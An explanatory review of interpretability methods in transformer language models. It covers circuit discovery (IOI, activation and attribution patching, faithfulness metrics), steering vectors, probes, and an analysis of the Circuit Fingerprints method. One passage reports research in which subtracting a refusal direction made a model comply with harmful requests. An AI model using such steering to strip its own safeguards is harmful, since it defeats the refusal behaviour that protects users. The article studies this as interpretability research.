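# Shared directions for circuit discovery and activation steering in transformer language models

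## Directions, circuits and steering in a transformer

A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how the model produces its output from these activations and the model's weights. They often describe what they find as *directions*, which are vectors in activation space that represent a feature of the text, such as its sentiment, or the difference between two possible outputs.

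Researchers use directions for both circuit discovery and activation steering. In circuit discovery, they look for the parts of a model that carry out some computation, and a direction can show which parts contribute to it. In activation steering, they add a direction to the activations while the model runs to change what it writes. Both practices operate on the same vectors inside the same models, so they are probably related. How much they share is harder to determine, and stating the question precisely requires some technical definitions.

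### The residual stream

At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token and its place in the text, and every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, supplied much of the vocabulary for this. Their name for the running vector is the residual stream, and at any depth it is simply a sum:

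residual stream = embedding + outputs of all earlier attention heads + outputs of all earlier MLPs

Attention heads and MLPs (explained below) are the model's components. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads and one MLP each. Ignoring constant bias terms, its final vector at a position is therefore the sum of one embedding and 156 component outputs. Each component "reads" from the stream through one linear map and "writes" its output back through another. This output stays in the stream for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

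To measure how much of a direction a vector contains, we take the dot product of the two, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If the direction vector has length 1, the dot product is the length of the other vector's projection onto it, with a minus sign if the projection points the opposite way. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so a measurement of the stream can be split into the contributions of the components that wrote to it. For example, if one head contributes (2, 0) to a two-entry stream and another contributes (1, 1), the stream is (3, 1). Its dot product with the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 2.6, of which the first head supplied 1.2 and the second 1.4.

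The last step of the model is itself a set of dot products. Every token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and the dot product of the final stream with that vector is the token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The model's preference for "Mary" over "Bob" is then the dot product of the stream with a single direction, the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "Bob". A researcher can divide this preference among the 156 components. (GPT-2 rescales the stream just before the last step, an operation known as layer normalisation, so the shares are exact only if one holds the rescaling fixed.)

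### Attention heads and MLPs

Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and Elhage and colleagues split each head into two parts. The QK circuit, for query and key, determines where the head looks. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position up to and including it. The dot products of query and keys, after a normalisation, become attention weights that add up to 1. The OV circuit, for output and value, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. For position i the output is

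head output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from position i to position j, xⱼ is the stream at j, and W_O W_V is a fixed matrix. With the attention weights fixed, this is linear. A vector that someone adds to the stream at j comes out of the head as another vector, the same one every time up to scale. The QK side has no such regularity, since the weights depend on products of two stream vectors and then on a normalisation across positions.

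MLP layers work on one position at a time. Each maps the residual stream linearly to a larger set of neurons, typically four per dimension, applies a non-linear function to them, and maps the result back linearly. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

### A circuit for one sentence

A language model given the text "After Mary and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a bottle to" should continue with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), has become the standard test case for circuit discovery. A circuit is the subset of components and connections that is causally responsible for a behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small by hand. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above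 the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high.

The circuit has 26 attention heads. Its main route runs as follows:

1. At the second "Bob", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first "Bob" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) attend to the second "Bob" and copy that signal over. It enters the queries of the next group of heads and lowers their attention to "Bob".
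3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", now attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name into the stream, which raises its logit.

So the S-inhibition heads act through the QK side of the name movers, while "Mary" travels through their OV side. To check the last step, Wang and colleagues measured each name mover's output along a fixed direction by taking its dot product with the unembedding vector of a name. The more a head attended to the name, the larger the dot product (correlation above 0.81).

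The circuit also contains two *negative name movers*, which write against the name they attend to, making the right answer less likely. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do little then supplied the name.

### Activation patching and its approximations

The main method for finding circuits is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure in detail. For the IOI sentence, we might first run the model on a corrupted text, with "Sally gave a bottle to" in place of "Bob gave a bottle to", so that "Mary" and "Bob" become about equally likely, and save the activations. We then run the model on the original text, but overwrite the output of one head with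 its saved value. If the preference for "Mary" drops, the head mattered. We repeat this for every head and MLP.

That version tests whether a component is necessary. Pasting clean activations into the corrupted run instead tests which components suffice to restore the answer, and the two tests can disagree. If a behaviour needs both A and B, breaking A alone ruins it, but restoring A alone does nothing. If either is enough, as with the name movers and their backups, breaking one has little effect, while restoring one has a large effect.

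The choice of corrupted text matters as much. Changing "Mary and Bob … Bob" to "Bob and Mary … Mary" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "Bob", but the right answer is still the first name in the text. Patching therefore finds components that carry the name and misses those that carry only its position. A circuit is always specific to the contrast between the inputs used to find it, and directions computed from contrasting inputs have the same limitation.

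Patching is slow. Researchers usually want the important connections as well as the important components, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections, or edges, in GPT-2 small alone. Each needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, replaces all of these runs with a linear estimate:

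effect of patching ≈ (z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z is a component's output on the clean text, z′ is its output on the corrupted text, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss (for IOI, the negative of the logit difference) at the point where the output arrives. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimate for every edge at once. The estimate is again a dot product, which measures how far the activation moved along the direction in which the loss is most sensitive.

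In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to edges, calling the method edge attribution patching (EAP). On a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP scores correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered circuits that people had found by hand about as well as much slower methods did, or better. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two classes of failure that make attribution patching miss important components.

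One weakness is easy to picture. The gradient may be zero at the clean input even though the output changes a good deal on the way to the corrupted one, as when a curve is flat at the point where one happens to stand. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs:

effect of patching ≈ (z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇L at the k-th blend

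Five blends were enough in practice. EAP-IG is the baseline against which newer methods usually have to show themselves.

### Scoring a circuit

Suppose a method proposes a circuit. Hanna and colleagues test it by running the model on the clean text while giving every edge outside the circuit its value from the corrupted text. If the circuit is right, the model should still prefer "Mary". They also warn that overlap with a known circuit is no substitute for this test, since two circuits can share most of their components and behave differently. Faithfulness puts a number on it:

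f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, M the full model, and ∅ the model with every component replaced. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it matches the full model. Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, though they filled in the rest of the model with average activations and compared the two numbers directly. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that omits the negative name movers may prefer "Mary" more strongly than GPT-2 small itself does.

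Faithfulness depends on how large a circuit one allows. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore plot f against circuit size k, the fraction of edges in the circuit, and take areas:

- **CPR**, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, ∫ f(Cₖ) dk. Higher is better. It rewards finding the components that help with the task.
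- **CMD**, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. It rewards circuits that behave like the model, faults included.

If f stays between 0 and 1, CPR and CMD add up to 1 and carry the same information. If f rises above 1, one score no longer determines the other. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for IOI on GPT-2 small in which the best CPR was 2.43, while the entries' CMD lay between 0.02 and 0.03.

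Random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, the same score as circuits that recover nothing until they contain the entire model. That score is below 1 because MIB measures f at ten sizes, the last two being half of the edges and all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything with 5% would score about 0.03, so a low CMD shows that fairly small circuits work but gives little information about the very smallest. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding components with negative effects, because these enter the circuit early and lower f.

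### Steering vectors

Steering skips the search for components. One picks a layer and adds a vector to the stream there while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation, v the steering vector and α a number that sets the strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, got v from just two prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model separately, subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued some other text. After "I hate you because", the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A similar vector for weddings brought GPT-2-XL onto that topic more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without it.

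Steering can also have damaging side effects, which are changes to text or tasks unrelated to the target. In a later version of the same paper, on text from an abusive web forum, the love-minus-hate vector lowered the toxicity score only from 0.323 to 0.305, but raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, from 19.3 to 48.0.

More examples give a steadier vector. The usual method, called difference of means, takes the average activation over examples with a property and subtracts the average over examples without it.

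v = mean of h over examples with the property − mean of h over examples without it

In *What Drives Representation Steering*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) computed a steering vector for refusal from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at one chosen layer and token position. They added it to make a model refuse harmless requests and subtracted it to make the model comply with harmful ones.

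In a toy case, suppose two examples with the property have activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), with mean (4, 1), and two without it have (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). The difference between the means is v = (3, −1). Steering the activation (2, 2) with α = 0.5 gives (3.5, 1.5), and its dot product with v rises from 4 to 9. Adding αv always increases the dot product with v by α times the squared length of v. This arithmetic doesn't show whether the model's text changes, which depends on what the later layers compute from the altered stream.

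### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also get a direction by training a probe, a classifier, usually linear, that detects a property from activations. A linear probe computes w · h + b and classifies the property as present when the result is positive, so w is a detection direction. A probe can succeed by using any pattern that accompanies the property, including one that the model never uses.

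The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC can also measure circuit discovery methods if the true circuit is known. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known IOI circuit and checked how well each method's scores separated the true edges from the rest. The best version of EAP-IG reached 0.81.

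Sparse autoencoders are small networks that find directions without labeled data. They learn to reconstruct each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can name. In most versions, each dictionary entry has one vector for measuring how active it is and another, possibly different, for reconstructing the activation. On MIB's tests of locating the variables in a task, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the individual coordinates of the activation vector.

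### Two lines of work

Circuit discovery and steering both took shape in 2022 and 2023, mostly in separate papers. The IOI circuit was published in November 2022, and attribution patching and EAP followed in 2023. Turner and colleagues trace the idea of a steering vector to Subramani and colleagues (2022), who used optimisation to find each new vector. Turner and colleagues published their own method, which needs less compute, in August 2023. Two related methods came out around the same time: Li and colleagues' inference-time intervention, which used linear probes to choose where to steer, and Zou and colleagues' representation engineering.

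The two groups also measured different things. Circuit researchers mostly used matched pairs of sentences with a single-token answer and scored faithfulness, while steering researchers let the model write freely and judged the tone, topic or fluency of the result. A good score in one literature is therefore weak evidence of a good score in the other. This divide is part of a wider problem in interpretability. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), finds that most studies rely on ad hoc evaluations and share no theoretical foundations.

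*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) argues that directions for both circuit discovery and steering can be taken from the activations of the answer tokens, each run through the model alone. If this is right, adding or subtracting a direction that identifies the heads responsible for "Mary" rather than "Bob" should also change which name the model writes. But the two tasks may need different directions, since a direction could be excellent for measuring and useless for steering, or the reverse.

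## When theory predicts one direction for detection and steering

"Detection and steering use the same direction" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The strictest claim is that detection and steering use the same vector, up to a positive scale factor, so the cosine between the two directions (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) is 1. Some methods use one vector for both by design. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) train a predictor for a concept on each layer's activations, extract the vector to which the predictor is most sensitive, and steer by adding that vector to the layer's activations. This made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B write in Shakespearean English. A vector learned for detection can therefore steer, though a different vector might steer better.

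A weaker claim is that both vectors lie in the same subspace, such as a particular plane, with any angle between them. Any two vectors lie in some plane, so this claim is trivial unless the subspace is defined independently of them.

Different vectors can act through the same components. Suppose an attention head responds only to the sum of its input's two entries. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) to the input then has the same effect on the head's output, even though the two vectors are perpendicular. Using the same vector for detection and steering also doesn't guarantee that both involve the same components. Measuring along a direction identifies the components that write to it, while steering along it works through later components that read from it. In the IOI circuit, for example, S-inhibition heads write a signal that name movers read.

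Saurez and colleagues' proposal about answer tokens is of the strictest kind, and most of the relevant theory also concerns single vectors.

### Measuring and changing a concept at the last layer

The usual reason to expect one vector for both detection and steering is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in the representations they treat as the same. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) had already distinguished three versions in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The words in pairs such as "king" and "queen" might all differ by a common vector, a linear probe might measure the concept, or adding some vector might change the concept without changing others. They proved how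 the three are related at the model's last step, where the model multiplies the final stream h by the unembedding vectors.

Suppose that "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and all similar differences point along one vector m. The log-odds of the female word over the male word are then a positive multiple of h · m, so m measures the concept. The vector also leaves out correlations that a trained probe could learn. For example, if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe could learn to treat French as evidence of maleness.

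Changing the concept is harder, because the push should leave other concepts where they were. Take four words with two-entry unembedding vectors:

| | male | female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

The male-to-female vector is (1, 0) and the English-to-French vector is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the stream raises the logit of "queen" relative to "king" by 1, but it also raises "roi" relative to "king" by 1, which shifts the model toward French. Adding (1, −1) raises "queen" relative to "king" by the same amount without changing "roi" relative to "king". The cosine similarity between (1, 0), which measures gender, and (1, −1), which changes only gender, is 0.71.

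Park and colleagues give a general formula for the second vector:

s = C⁻¹m

Here m is the measuring vector, s is the steering vector, and C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary, which records how their entries vary together. For the four words, C⁻¹ is proportional to the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, −1), as it should. The same matrix defines what they call the causal inner product:

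⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀC⁻¹b

The causal inner product replaces the ordinary dot product between concept vectors. Under it, concepts that can vary independently have perpendicular vectors. The gender and language vectors above have an ordinary dot product of 1 and a causal inner product of 0.

If we multiply every unembedding vector by C^(−1/2) and every stream vector by C^(1/2), m and s become the same vector and the model's probabilities don't change. But the model doesn't work in those coordinates. Its output probabilities depend only on the products h · u, where u is an unembedding vector, and many coordinate systems give the same products with different angles between concepts. Training for the right probabilities therefore gives no reason to expect m and s to point the same way in the model's own coordinates. They do so only when m is an eigenvector of C, meaning that C stretches m without turning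 it.

The result assumes that concepts are binary, that each output word has a definite value for each concept, and that there are enough freely varying concepts to span the whole space. It also assumes that knowing whether a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French, for example, gives no information about whether it is female. Even under these assumptions, the theory leaves one number per dimension undetermined, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as whether the output is about an animal. The 2023 theory doesn't cover the intermediate layers, where most circuits lie and most steering takes place.

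In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the word pairs for 26 of 27 concepts shared a direction. After "Long live the", adding the male-to-female steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". The same vector left the odds of "King" against "king" unchanged. These results are encouraging, but adding m itself would also have raised "queen" over "king", so the support for the formula comes from the concepts that did not change. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicularity Park and colleagues observed occurs practically everywhere, including places where it should not. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular anyway.

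Logit differences can also hide side effects. Steering may leave "King" and "king" level with each other while some third word takes probability from both. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, raise this problem with the earlier tests and look at the whole probability distribution instead. They start from a probe w and ask which activation gives the probe a chosen reading while changing the output distribution least. A small step towards it satisfies

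C(h) Δh = εw

where ε is a small number and C(h) is again a covariance of unembedding vectors, but now weighted by the model's current probabilities. The push therefore depends on the text so far, and it changes direction as steering proceeds. On this account there is no single best steering vector, even for one concept at one layer.

They call adding w directly a "type mismatch" because a probe turns activations into scores and is not itself a displacement of activations. Direct addition is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean. When they added probes directly in Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, probability often moved to unrelated words, and their own method reduced this effect. Direct addition worked much better for several concepts when the added vector was a difference of mean activations, although the ranking of unrelated words could still change. Their guarantee assumes a perfect probe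 and, like the 2023 theorem, applies only to the last step of the model.

### Filters and patterns

A second argument against treating the detection and steering directions as identical comes from brain imaging and doesn't depend on facts about transformers. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes filters, which extract a signal from data, from patterns, which show where the signal appears.

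In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the signal is present only in the first sensor. A surgeon who read the filter as a map of brain function might cut in the wrong place. Adding (1, −1) to the readings to strengthen the signal would be a similar mistake, because a stronger signal would not change the second reading.

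For activations, let Δμ be the difference of means, and let Σ be the within-class covariance, which records how activations vary among examples of the same class. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same Σ, the best linear detector is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that no other score then has a higher AUROC. The inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. Haufe and colleagues also show that multiplying a filter by the covariance of all the activations, both classes together, recovers its pattern. For w, this pattern is a multiple of Δμ, so the usual steering vector, the difference of means, is the best detector's pattern.

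The two vectors point in the same direction when multiplying Δμ by Σ changes only its length. This happens, for example, if activations vary equally in every direction. Haufe and colleagues state the condition as uncorrelated channels, but the channels' variances matter too, as the example below shows.

This argument and the one about the last layer both use an inverse covariance, but for different purposes. In the last-layer argument, Park, Choe and Veitch apply the inverse covariance of *words* to a measuring vector to get a steering vector. Here, applying the inverse covariance of *activations* to a difference of means gives a detector.

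### An example in two dimensions

Let the difference of means be (1, 1). Within each class, let the first coordinate have variance 4 and the second 0.25, with no correlation between them. The property shifts both coordinates equally, but the second is much less noisy, so a good detector relies on it almost entirely:

w = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)

The cosine between w and (1, 1) is 4.25 / (4.01 × 1.41), or about 0.75.

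To get the AUROC along any direction w, divide the gap between the class means by the standard deviation within a class,

d′ = w · Δμ / √(wᵀΣw)

and then take Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Along the detector d′ is 2.06, and along the difference of means it is 0.97.

| Direction | At length 1 | AUROC | Movement along Δμ from a unit push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best detector | (0.06, 1.00) | 0.93 | 0.75 |
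| Difference of means | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

If only movement along the difference of means affects the target behaviour, a unit push along the detector has three quarters of the effect of a unit push along the difference of means. The rest of the push, with a length of 0.66, is perpendicular to the difference of means and may do nothing or cause side effects.

The detector's score is also a poor measure of how well steering along w has worked. Suppose we start at the mean of the class without the property and push along w until the score matches that of the other class's mean. This takes a push of length 1.06 and moves the activation to about (0.07, 1.06) instead of (1, 1), with almost no change in the noisy coordinate. The push covers only 56% of the distance between the means, measured along Δμ.

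This prediction depends on the assumption about what affects behaviour, which activation statistics can't establish. For a small push, the change in an output is the dot product of the push with that output's gradient, as in attribution patching. If later layers used only the second coordinate, the gradient would point along (0, 1), and a unit push along the detector would have a larger effect than one along the difference of means, in the ratio 1.00 to 0.71. The statistical argument predicts that the two vectors differ, but not which steers better. That has to be measured, and Sadeghi and Becker found that directions closer to the difference of means steered better for truthfulness and sentiment in three models.

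### Why a working vector need not be the model's own

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that even if a vector steers well in measurements, this doesn't show that the model itself uses that vector to represent the concept, because many other vectors would have had the same effect.

Their proof is short. For a small push v, the change in the logits is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the logits' sensitivities to each entry of the activation. If some vector v₀ has no effect, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

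J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ works as well, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. For instance, if an output depends only on the sum of two entries, then (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all raise it by 2.

It is less clear whether real models have such a v₀. A model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand stream dimensions, so every push may change some logit a little. J also differs from prompt to prompt, and pushing along v₀ would have to leave the logits unchanged on all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that around 90% of dimensions are inert, but they base this figure on how activations vary over 200 prompts, not on J. Pushing along a direction in which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect. Also, with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can produce variation along at most 199 directions,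 so most of a space with thousands of dimensions would look inert regardless of the model.

They also steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, including formality and sentiment. For each trait, they compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and scored the resulting text with automatic classifiers. Averaged over traits, the scores differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible difference. On one set of prompts, however, the gap reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

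Their logit measurements support a weaker conclusion than their proof does. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the logits 85–105% as far as steering with v had, and in Llama 54–84% as far. An inert vector would not have moved them at all. The models' outputs therefore changed considerably in ways the trait scores didn't capture.

Even the weaker conclusion means that we can't infer that a vector is the one the model uses just because it steers the model successfully. Many vectors can get the same score on a coarse measure of tone or topic. In one of Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparisons, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 scored about the same, though this would also happen if neither vector had much effect. A stronger case needs evidence from inside the model, such as a comparison between the steered activation and the one the model produces when it does the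 task without steering.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares two interventions on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to apply a series of moves to a hidden state and write down the state after each one. The first intervention edited a 16-dimensional subspace that carried part of the state, and the model then applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time. The second added a function vector, built from the average outputs of selected attention heads, and the model produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples. The two interventions look similar in behaviour, but their median cosine was 0.25, and only 6–13% of the function vector's squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. A random vector in that model would have about 0.4% of its squared length there, so there was some overlap.

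Their other comparison used two language tasks, turning verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. The function vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without correct examples of the task. When scaled down to that size, they had little effect. Pasting in the activation that the model itself produces when it performs the task had less than 2% as much effect at the steered layer alone as at that layer and every later one. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical. In both cases, though, the function vectors that worked did not recreate the model's own activation at the steered layer.

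## Finding circuits by alignment with answer-token directions

Saurez and colleagues assume that circuits are stable structures in a model's weights, so the same components recall a capital city whether the question is about France or Germany. They infer that a token such as "Paris" passes through the same components when it appears in the input as when the model is about to produce it, so its activations should contain a "fingerprint" of the circuit.

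They hypothesize that running an answer token through the model alone reveals the pathways that would produce it. They also propose that a component belongs to the circuit that distinguishes one answer from another if and only if it responds differently to the two tokens. If this is right, two one-word runs, on "Mary" and on "Bob", would be enough to find the IOI circuit.

The criterion seems to miss some heads in the IOI circuit and include many irrelevant ones. When a model processes a single token, each attention head has only one position to attend to, so the attention weight is 1 and the head outputs W_O W_V x regardless of its QK circuit. (Some models add a start-of-text marker, which gives the head a second position.) The duplicate token heads in the IOI circuit attend from the second "Bob" to the first, which they can't do when the input contains only one "Bob". "Mary" and "Bob" also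 have different embeddings, so practically every head gives different outputs for them, including heads that do nothing for IOI.

Saurez and colleagues test a more modest algorithm, which takes directions from the lone answer tokens but measures the components on ordinary pairs of prompts. Good results would therefore support the claim that answer tokens supply useful directions for finding circuits, but would provide little evidence about whether the "if and only if" holds.

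### Scoring components

For IOI, the method first runs "Mary" and "Bob" separately and subtracts their last-layer streams:

Δr = r(Mary) − r(Bob)

It then runs a clean and a corrupted prompt and records the change in each component's output, Δo, at the final token. This is the output in the component's own space, before the output matrix W maps it to the residual stream. For a head in GPT-2 small, this space has 64 dimensions, while the stream has 768. The transposed output matrix carries the target direction into the component's space, and the score is a dot product there:

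t = WᵀΔr / ‖Δr‖

S = Δo · t

Saurez and colleagues contrast this with a "naïve" approach that projects each component's output onto Δr in the residual stream. They argue that the naïve version is noisy because W mixes the component's computation with the geometry of the shared stream. But the two versions give the same number:

Δo · WᵀΔr = (WΔo) · Δr

The stream is a sum of component outputs, and the embedding cancels because both prompts end in the same token, so the published scores sum to the total change in the stream along the target direction. Rescaling t to length 1 for each component would make a difference, but the scores would no longer add up to that total.

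### Scoring connections

S-inhibition heads matter for IOI because they change the queries of the name movers, and a head can do this without writing anything along Δr. To give such heads credit, Saurez and colleagues divide the input of each head j among the earlier components, separately for its query, key and value. For the key, component i's share is

Rᵢⱼ = (Δoᵢ · W_KΔk) / (Δrⱼ · W_KΔk)

Here Δoᵢ is the change in i's output, now in the stream; Δrⱼ is the change in the whole stream that reaches j; and W_KΔk is the stream direction that carries the relevant difference in keys. The shares add up to 1, but individual shares can be negative or far greater than 1. If two components contribute 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1 and their shares are 50 and −49.

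It's unclear where Δk comes from. Saurez and colleagues describe it in one place as a difference between answer tokens, but elsewhere they write that the query, key and value differences come from the prompts. If the differences come from the prompts, the answer tokens affect the connections only through the scores of the receiving heads.

The next step decides how much of a head's score to assign to its query, key and value. Each of the three can use activations from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. Saurez and colleagues compute the head's output for each combination and measure its alignment with the target. They then use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. A channel's Shapley value is the average change from switching it to its clean activations, taken over every order in which one could switch the three:

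φ_Q = ⅓(S_Q − S_∅) + ⅙(S_QK − S_K) + ⅙(S_QV − S_V) + ⅓(S_QKV − S_KV)

The subscripts list the channels that use clean activations. The three Shapley values add up to S_QKV − S_∅, which is the head's score. Mixing activations this way is a small intervention on one head, but doesn't require rerunning the rest of the model. An MLP has only one input channel, so it doesn't need this split.

Finally, the algorithm works backwards from the last layer. Each component's total importance starts as its own score, and the algorithm then passes credit from each component to the components that feed it.

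### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and Δr = (4, 3). Scaling Δr to length 1 gives the target direction (0.8, 0.6). Heads A and B both feed a later head C. Between the two prompts, C's output changes by (1, 0.5) in its own space, and its output matrix has rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). Multiplying the target by the transpose of that matrix gives (1.4, 1.2). C's score is the dot product of this vector with C's output change, 1.4 × 1 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 2.0. Computing the score in the stream gives the same result, because C's output there changes by (1, 2) and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0.

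Suppose the target direction is (0.8, 0.6), and three components A, B and C change the stream by (1, 0), (3, −4) and (1, 2). A's score is 0.8, B's is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, and C's is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. Together they change the stream by (5, −2), and the dot product of that change with the target is 2.8, the sum of the three scores.

Suppose C's key doesn't matter, its query depends on the stream along (1, 0), and its value depends on the stream along (0, −1). A supplies a quarter of the query signal and none of the value signal, and B supplies the rest. The alignment of C's output with the target is −1.0 with everything corrupted, 0.4 with only the query clean, −0.8 with only the value clean, and 1.0 with both clean. Switching the query to clean raises the alignment by 1.4 if the value is corrupted and by 1.8 if the value is clean. The Shapley value is 1.6 for the query, the average of these two increases,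 and 0.4 for the value. These are 80% and 20% of C's score.

A's share of C's input is therefore 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and B's is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. The natural next step is to divide C's 2.0 in these proportions, giving 0.4 to A and 1.6 to B. The published algorithm does something else. Its formula for a connection already multiplies by the importance of the receiving head, and the line that updates the totals multiplies by it again. The formula also contains the raw Shapley values, whereas the algorithm refers to "ratios". The choice changes which head comes out on top:

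| Total importance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score only | 0.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Fractions, multiplied once | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Fractions, multiplied twice | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Raw Shapley values, multiplied twice | 2.4 | 6.4 | 2.0 |

When one uses fractions, multiplying twice makes the ranking depend on the units. If all the scores were ten times smaller, B would drop from first place to last. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a head that strengthens a negative name mover would get the same credit as a head that strengthens an ordinary one. The code behind the benchmark results may well use a more sensible version, but one can't tell from the text which version it uses.

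### Benchmark results

Saurez and colleagues tested the method on IOI, subject-verb agreement (for example, choosing between "has" and "have") and multiple-choice questions, using four models with 124 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They left out multiple choice for GPT-2 small, which can't do the task. Each cell below lists the CMD (lower is better) of EAP, EAP-IG and Circuit Fingerprints, in that order.

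| Model | IOI | Subject-verb agreement | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.09 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.05 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.05 / 0.09 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.02 / 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.13 / 0.05 / 0.13 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.01 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.04 / 0.07 |

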